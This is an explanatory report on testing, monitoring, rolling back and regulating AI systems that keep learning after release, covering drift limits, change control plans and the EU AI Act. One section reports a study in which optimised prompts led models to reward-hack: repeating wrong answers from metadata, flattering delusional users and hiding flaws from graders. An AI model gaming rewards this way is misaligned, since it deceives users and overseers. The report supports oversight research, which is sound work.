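Few operators could run 63,000 test cases every five hours, so a gate will usually miss a loss of 0.1 percentage points. If the gate lets each version be that much worse than the one before, 144 updates can take the controller from 99% to 84.6%, a loss of 14.4 points, without an alarm. Operators can catch this decline by comparing every version with the same fixed reference. After ten such losses, about two days after the decline began, the controller is one point below the reference, and a test with 800 cases has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

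These figures assume a fresh random sample of cases. If the operator reuses the same 800 cases every time, the gate will tend to pass versions that happen to do well on them, so the operator needs to replace some of them regularly.

### Which earlier versions to compare with

Drug researchers call this kind of accumulated loss bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for software that diagnoses a disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

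In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them, so each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version, every update was acceptable, and both measures declined significantly.

Comparing updates only with the original version protects the original level of performance but none of the later gains. When the proposed updates first improved and then alternately worsened and improved, this policy performed about as badly as approving everything. Feng and colleagues therefore designed policies that compare an update with every version approved so far. These controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates, although in the second simulation the lax comparison with the last version gave slightly better average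 performance.

Feng and colleagues' policies also keep a version out until the data show that it is acceptable. With too few test cases, they block nearly everything, whereas a gate that looks for a decline lets nearly everything through because it releases any version that the data don't show to be harmful. To limit mistakes over a long series of tests, the strictest policy has a budget for wrong approvals. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is old enough.

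The guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay much the same. The researchers note that it is hard even to define a bad approval when the ranking of versions changes often. This is a serious limitation for continual learning, which operators adopt mainly because conditions change.

### Comparing versions case by case

An operator can get more information from the same test cases by looking at which results changed. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 888. If the two versions had been tested on different sets of cases, chance alone would produce a drop this large about 19% of the time. But suppose they were tested on the same cases and their results differ on only 30, of which 21 got worse and 9 got better. If the update were harmless, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and 21 or more would get worse only about 2% of the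 time.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applied this method, a one-sided version of McNemar's test, to language models compressed to reduce running costs. With about 20,000 questions, the test detected a fall of 0.3 percentage points in the score of a 70-billion-weight model. Between two runs of the same smaller model, rounding errors changed the score on 1.3% of questions, so an operator can't treat every changed answer as drift.

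They also suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. In one set of 12,032 questions, nearly half had the same result in ten slightly randomised runs, and the remaining questions still showed more than 85% of the changes that compression caused. This shortcut is riskier for a controller that learns. It would remove a request that the model refuses every time, although this is one of the cases where a change matters most.

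### Limits on distance from a tested version

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. If the model moved too far, evaluators would have to test it again. Engineers can measure this distance in several ways, each of which misses different kinds of change.

The distance between the two sets of weights is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. The network from the previous section refuses a harmful request when θ₁ + θ₂ is above zero, and both weights start at 1. Moving them to (0, 2) keeps the sum at 2, so the network still refuses. Moving them to (0, 0) covers the same distance but lowers the sum to 0, so the network stops refusing.

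Engineers can instead compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to each possible output. The usual measure is the average KL divergence,

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_a\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right]$$

where x is an input and a an output. An average can hide a rare but serious change. Suppose the new version differs only on 1 prompt in 1,000, where its chance of refusing falls from 99% to 1%. The average divergence is 0.0045. A harmless change of style that raises the chance of one wording from 50% to 60% on every prompt gives 0.020, more than four times as much. A separate limit for prompts that the model should refuse would catch the first change, as long as the operator has collected the right prompts.

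Measured behaviour, such as the refusal rate, is closest to what the operator cares about, but tests take time and can miss changes that nobody anticipated. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) proposes a faster check for agents that learn by editing text files, which scores the edit itself. The software converts the old and new text into vectors and calculates how far the edit moves along a direction associated with a trait. It correctly identified whether the tendency to seek sensitive data increased or decreased for 62 of 68 labelled edits. Such a score could help operators decide which edits to test first, but results for one trait and 68 edits are too little evidence for approving edits automatically.

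The Oxford initiative also proposes monitoring the internal mechanisms that implement refusals. If researchers had identified 50 features that make a network refuse, software could check those 50 after every update and perhaps detect a change in them before the network's behaviour changed. The initiative acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed network and that nobody has mature tools for tracking these features as a network learns.

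### A prior as a soft limit

A Bayesian prior centred on the tested version discourages drift without forbidding it. Training then maximises

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)-\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2s^2}$$

where θ_ref contains the tested weights and s is the prior's standard deviation. A small s makes movement expensive, so a change needs strong evidence.

The prior's influence fades as data accumulate. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 100, one piece of feedback moves an estimate about 1% of the way to the value the feedback indicates. A hundred pieces that agree move it 50%, and 900 move it 90%. Enough consistent feedback can therefore move the controller's estimates to almost any value, even if the feedback is false.

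Pulling the weights back toward a reference at every update, as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process does, keeps small changes in the same direction from adding up indefinitely. If each update pushes the controller 0.1 units in the same direction and the pull then removes 5% of its distance from the reference, the distance levels off at 1.9 units. Without the pull, it would reach 14.4 units after 144 updates. The pull acts equally on useful learning, and with a stronger push the controller would settle further from the reference. An operator who needs to guarantee a maximum distance has to add a hard limit and reject or shrink any update that would cross it.

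### A small adjustable part and per-user state

Freezing most of a controller leaves less to test and makes learning easier to undo, but the small part that still learns can have large effects. For example, Neural-Fly adapts only 12 coefficients, but extreme values could make the drone push hard in the wrong direction. The Oxford initiative suggests keeping safety behaviour in a stable component and letting a separate one learn, though today's language models have no such division.

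*Jev-DLC* keeps learning separate for each user. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-DLC*, describe a system that chooses one action from a list, after which the user accepts the choice or replaces it with another. A frozen model scores the options, and a small record for each user adjusts the scores. The record includes counts of the kinds of action the user has preferred and two lists of 32 numbers that store the direction of past corrections. After a correction, the software changes each list μ by

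$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\tau d,\qquad \tau=\min\left(C,\frac{\ell}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\right)$$

Here d is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected actions, and ℓ is how far the scores fall short of ranking the preferred action clearly higher. The list moves just far enough to correct the ranking, or less if the cap C limits the move.

The system chose correctly 44.8% of the time on a test with recurring actions. The frozen model alone chose correctly 39.4% of the time, or 42.4% when given the user's four latest interactions. Each user's record took up at most 324 bytes, so a million users would need at most 324 megabytes. Deleting a record restores the frozen model's choices exactly.

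In this design, one person's false feedback can't affect anyone else, and a fixed filter removes forbidden actions before the system chooses, so no amount of feedback can bring them back. However, the cap limits each update but not their sum, and the operator ends up with a slightly different version for each user.

### Text memory that people can read

Tablan and colleagues' July 2026 banking study gives an idea of how much a frozen model can learn through text alone. The table also includes a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested only without a memory and with corrections.

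| Model | What the memory learned from | Success per attempt | Requests solved at least once, of 97 | Chance that a success was followed by another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

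Even with corrections, Mistral Large failed on 83% of its attempts. Corrections helped it solve many new requests, but not solve them reliably. After it solved a request, its next attempt at that request succeeded 65% of the time. This was hardly more than the 61% without any memory, where successes were repeated because some requests are easier than others. The share of requests it solved on all four attempts was 3.1% in every condition. That measure understates learning, though, because it excludes requests that the agent fails once and then always solves.

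With the memory, the agent runs additional searches in each conversation and then writes down what it learned. The researchers left out the verdicts condition for Claude Sonnet 5 because of the cost. They ran each condition only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

The software acts as a small release gate for rules. It saves nothing during a conversation, so a confident mistake cannot become a rule before feedback arrives. If the agent learns only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but may not guess the right action. After a correction, the software rejects a rule that leaves out an important value, and it instructs the agent never to weaken a verified rule. That instruction is sensible when every correction is accurate, as in the experiment, but in ordinary use it would also protect a rule based on a mistaken correction. The rules were readable,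 but no person reviewed them.

Memories built by one model also worked for others. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with the memory Claude Sonnet 5 had built, far more often than with its own. A company could therefore replace its model and keep what the old one had learned, including any bad rules not yet removed.

### Learning by rewriting the prompt

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a method in which a frozen model learns through changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions it is given. The model attempts a batch of tasks, and a second language model reads the attempts and their rewards and proposes a revised prompt. If the revised prompt earns more reward on the same batch, the software tests it on other tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates for further improvement.

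The experiments used three tasks with faulty rewards. One rewarded wrong answers that appeared in a question's metadata. Another rewarded agreement with a user's delusional ideas, but only if the user's history showed that they trusted AI. In the third, a model could get a better grade by hiding flaws in its own answer. Optimised prompts that led to frequent reward hacking usually described the trick in plain language. Models that learned the same tricks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

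Developers can also repair readable instructions by deleting passages, which they can't do with weights. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the passages that described the hack. The score on the faulty reward fell, but performance on the intended task improved and hacking became less common, without any retraining.

The conditions made the hacks easier to find than they might be in practice. Most runs asked the optimising model to look for hacks, although prompts still seemed easier to monitor even without that request. In the main test of the repair, the editing model was also told which hack to remove. All the hacks were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. A few prompts caused hacking without describing it.

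In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, and a single prompt can hold only a limited amount of information. An operator might therefore use both methods. In one experiment, the optimising model received answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and wrote a prompt that reproduced some of that model's behaviour. Engineers could use this technique to get a readable, though possibly incomplete, description of what a weight update has taught a model.

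### Rollback and update logs

Saving old versions takes few resources compared with training them. A model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 144 versions need less than a terabyte. If a fault appeared suddenly, engineers can test the middle version, narrow the search to the half in which the fault appeared, and repeat. This identifies the update that caused the fault in about eight tests. It doesn't work for gradual drift, because no single update caused it.

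Restoring the earlier weights may not be enough to undo a faulty update. Data that the faulty version collected may still be queued for the next training run, and training on it could reintroduce the fault. Any text memory written while the faulty version was running also needs checking.

The Oxford initiative recommends detailed logs of what a model has learned from deployment. A useful entry would identify the model version, its parent version, the training data, the reward rule and the test results. Each of Cursor's updates uses billions of tokens, so developers can use such a log to trace a fault to one batch but not to the conversation that caused it.

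Removing one piece of data is easy in a simple Bayesian model. The thermostat's prior of 20°C had the same variance as each correction, so its estimate after corrections to 23, 23 and 13°C is the average of all four numbers, 19.75°C. If the 13 was a mistake, the software can remove it by computing (4 × 19.75 − 13) / 3 = 22°C, exactly the estimate it would have had without the mistake.

Bad data can't be subtracted from a neural network this way, because each training step depends on the weights at that moment, so one bad example also affects every later step. The dependable method is to restore the checkpoint from before the bad data and repeat all later training without that data. If it entered at update 30 of 144, engineers have to redo 115 updates, which originally took 24 days. Even then, some influence may remain, because the later feedback came from users reacting to versions that had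 learned from the bad data.

Deleting text is simpler, but copies can remain. Tablan and colleagues' memory merges similar rules and derives new ones from groups of old ones, so deleting a bad rule doesn't delete the rules derived from it. The log has to record which earlier rules each rule came from.

### Evaluating trajectories instead of snapshots

When every user has a different version, nobody can test them all. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as well as how it behaves at release. Before release, evaluators would run many copies in a sandbox, a controlled environment with simulated users, and let each copy learn over many sessions. At regular intervals they would pause the learning, measure abilities and tendencies such as honesty, and resume it. Some simulated users would behave normally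 and others would try to corrupt the system.

The results would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how much effort an attacker needs. They would also provide training data for a predictive monitor, a program that uses a system's current state and likely next inputs to forecast how its behaviour will change. After the system is released, the monitor could warn an operator before it became dangerous, whereas an output filter can react only to what the system has already produced.

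Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles familiar from the study of dynamical systems. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of a system differ by 0.001 and each update doubles the difference, it exceeds 1 after ten updates. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten more updates, or about two days if the system updates every five hours.

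The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour, called attractors, and the sandbox may never reach the bad ones. In the earlier example of a greedy controller, about 9 in 100 copies got stuck with the worse action, so a sandbox with 20 copies would have a 15% chance of containing no stuck copies. Rarer patterns take far more runs to detect, and an attacker may look for inputs that no simulated user tried.

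The paper contains no experiments and leaves open how serious these obstacles are for real systems. It recommends starting with today's agents and designing learning methods that are easier to predict. One option is an update rule that shrinks differences between copies. Another, gated adaptation, stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable.

They also propose circuit-breakers, which pause learning or roll it back when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable. A circuit-breaker needs a safe state to return to. A coding agent can usually go back to yesterday's checkpoint, but a drone that restored its earlier wind coefficients in the middle of a storm would be correcting for much calmer air.

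## What regulators require of systems that change after approval

Regulators normally approve a product in the form in which its maker tested it. If the product keeps learning, the approval goes out of date, as safety tests do. Requiring a new approval for every update would be impractical, since a company that updates its product every five hours would need 144 approvals a month. US medical regulators and EU law instead let companies have some future changes assessed in advance. Aviation regulators have so far mostly planned for models that stop learning before they are used in flight.

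### Change control plans for US medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can include future changes to an AI-enabled device in its original application. The plan has three parts:

- the changes the company intends to make
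- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the changes it describes without applying again for each one. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a legal summary, notes that some modifications still require a new application.

For example, a company that sells software for reading scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The plan could require a test on 2,000 scans not used in training, and rule out any version that misses more tumours than the one the FDA authorised. The FDA would review these requirements once, and the company would apply them to every new version.

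A device with a change control plan does not necessarily learn continuously, because the plan can equally cover one new version a year that engineers train and test on the company's own computers. It is unclear whether any authorised device retrains a neural network while patients are using it.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

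Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains when a later change requires another assessment. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as a new one, but general EU guidance on product rules lets a company skip tests of anything the modification does not affect.

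Article 43(4) of the Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the initial assessment. Schnurr adds that the changes must also stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because anything beyond them could create new risks.

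A routine update is often hard to distinguish from a substantial modification. Schnurr's example is software that ranks job applicants and that an employer regularly retrains on the past year's applications. The new data are of the same kind as before, but the software may become less accurate for some demographic groups. Whether the retraining counts as a substantial modification depends partly on how broadly the provider described future changes at the start, which gives providers a reason to describe them broadly. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the distinction.

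The rule also applies to one system at a time. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The monitoring system uses a more sensitive alarm for high-risk patients. Suppose the threshold for high risk is 10%, and a planned update to the presurgical system lowers a patient's score from 11% to 9%. The patient now gets the less sensitive alarm, although nobody has changed the monitoring system. The update may improve the risk scores but make the combination less safe, without a substantial modification to either system.

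Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops. This describes predictive policing well, where patrols produce the records that determine the next patrols. The article less clearly covers a system that learns to flatter its users, since flattery is not obviously a bias in the Act's sense.

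### The new EU dates

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The requirements for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

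Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. It is unclear whether gradual self-retraining counts as a design change. If it doesn't, a provider could release a learning system just before the relevant date and let it change for years without meeting the new requirements.

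The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes many robots, out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### An insulin controller under both regimes

A hypothetical insulin pump shows how the US and EU rules would work. Its controller reads the patient's blood glucose and calculates a correction dose as

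$$\text{dose}=\frac{G-120}{S}$$

where G is the current glucose level in mg/dL, 120 is the target, and S is the controller's estimate of how far one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose. The controller learns S from the patient's readings but can't move it outside a range of 40 to 60. The company sells the pump only to patients whose true value lies in that range.

The worst error for safety is an estimate of 40 when the true value is 60. At a glucose level of 220 mg/dL, the controller then gives 2.5 units, which lower glucose by 150 mg/dL, to 70 mg/dL, roughly the bottom of the normal range. The company can test this case before it applies for approval, and the result remains valid no matter how the controller learns.

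Suppose the controller can also change its limits. An infection can make insulin less effective for a few days, so the controller might correctly learn a value of 30 and lower its limit to match. If the patient recovers before the controller adjusts, the same reading of 220 leads to a dose of 3.3 units. Glucose then falls by 200 mg/dL, to a life-threatening 20 mg/dL, and although the pump can stop giving more insulin, it can't remove what it has already delivered.

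The table shows how regulators would likely treat each kind of change. The EU column applies if the pump is a high-risk system already subject to the Act's requirements.

| What the controller changes | US | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate, between 40 and 60 | Part of the authorised function, so no new application | A planned change, so no new assessment |
| Its limits, as far as a reviewed plan allows | No new application | No new assessment if the initial one covered the change |
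| Its limits, beyond any plan | Probably a new application | A new assessment if the change affects compliance |

A plan that let the limits move anywhere would be difficult to approve, because the company could not assess the impact of the changes. The company would have to set outer limits, which would then serve the same purpose as the original ones. Even lowering the limit from 40 to 35 could bring glucose down to about 49 mg/dL in the worst case, so the company would need another safeguard, such as a cap on each dose. A controller that moves its limits overnight in a patient's home leaves no time for a new application or assessment, so the company would have to make it unable to exceed the plan.

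### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has considered only models that stop learning before approval. Its 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers these "frozen" models and excludes learning in operation. It also excludes reinforcement learning, even if the training takes place before approval. EASA said it would initially keep machine learning out of the two most critical categories of aircraft software.

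EASA has since proposed formal rules, which it says are partly meant to meet the requirements of the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step in a longer process. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, EASA states that learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". An organisation can train a new model offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. It must monitor the model in service and keep records that investigators can use after an accident.

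In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It calls for separate ways to show that each is safe. For learned AI, developers can do this during design and validation, Urban Air Mobility News reports. In a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety. The roadmap is a plan for future work, so it neither approves nor formally bans learning in flight.

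A frozen model can still adapt to some extent. The drone flown by Xing and colleagues recognised familiar winds without changing any weights, so the condition that the model be frozen would not rule it out. EASA's exclusion of reinforcement learning could still matter for similar controllers. Neural-Fly is harder to classify because its network stays frozen but 12 coefficients change throughout the flight. A regulator could treat updating them as online learning or as ordinary wind estimation, like that done by a Kalman filter.

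### Rules for general-purpose models

A general-purpose language model has no single intended purpose for an assessment to cover. Some laws instead apply to models based on the computing power used to train them. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that such laws, including the AI Act and California's SB 53, treat a model as a finished product with fixed abilities.

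The computing power used to train a model is a rough proxy for what it can do at release, but a less reliable one if the model keeps learning from its users. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 100 units of computing power, and a company releases one trained with 90. A university laboratory then uses it for months, and training the model on that work takes one more unit. The total of 91 is still below the threshold, even if the model has learned something dangerous about biology.

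Pre-release audits go out of date for the same reason. If each user's copy learns separately, there could be as many models as users. Some legal scholars prefer to regulate the company and its practices instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning would weaken this approach too, because important changes could happen after the company has finished its own work.

He presents this as speculative and adds that continual learning may prove harmless or may never arrive in general-purpose models. The argument is strongest for copies that users control. When a company hosts the model and trains every update itself, as Cursor did with Composer, a regulator can still require the company to test each version.

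A regulator would also need to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre discusses two ways to measure the change. One compares the models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, and the other uses indirect measures of how the developer altered the model. Both resemble the drift limits described earlier and would miss the same things.

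### Who is liable when users change the model

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the problem of liability with a model used in insurance. A developer takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for insurers. Over time, an insurance agent using the product unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients.

The agent's use of the model caused the harm, but the agent probably knows least about how it works. The developer knows most but no longer controls what the model learns. The software company chose to adapt the model to an industry with known risks of discrimination. The companies that build the most capable models now usually have both the expertise and the control, which makes them obvious targets for regulation, but continual learning could mean that different parties hold each.

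Under the AI Act, according to Schnurr, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. If the system counts as high-risk, this rule could apply to the software company, which retrained the model deliberately, but it fits the agent poorly because the agent only used the product. Deciding who was responsible would also require detailed update logs. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor individual copies continuously and warns that such monitoring could threaten users' privacy.

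### Tighter rules or faster updates

Advance approval is only as strict as the limits in the plan, which providers write and, in the EU, often assess themselves. A badly written plan could allow bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance that Feng and colleagues simulated. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every version to match a fixed reference. They could also require tests of connected systems, such as those in Schnurr's hospital, before any of them is updated.

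But stricter rules can keep a worse product in use. The hospital's update made risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose it would prevent 2 errors per 1,000 patients, and the hospital treats 10,000 patients a year. A six-month wait for approval would then lead to 10 avoidable errors. The EU's exemption for older systems creates a similar problem, because a company can avoid the new requirements by leaving an outdated design unchanged.

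Schnurr warns that heavy obligations for every trial of a new version would burden companies that update their systems often, but he also warns that a loose interpretation would undermine the Act. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules.

The two sides disagree more about changes that take effect before anyone has checked them than about planned, tested updates. The case for tighter rules is stronger for the insulin pump, because one wrong dose can kill and nobody can reverse it. A company could still release improvements quickly if it tested them outside the patient's pump and kept the dose limits fixed. A long review is harder to justify for software whose mistakes are easy to notice and undo. EU product guidance already takes some account of this difference, since its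 test for a substantial modification includes whether a change creates a new hazard or increases the risk.
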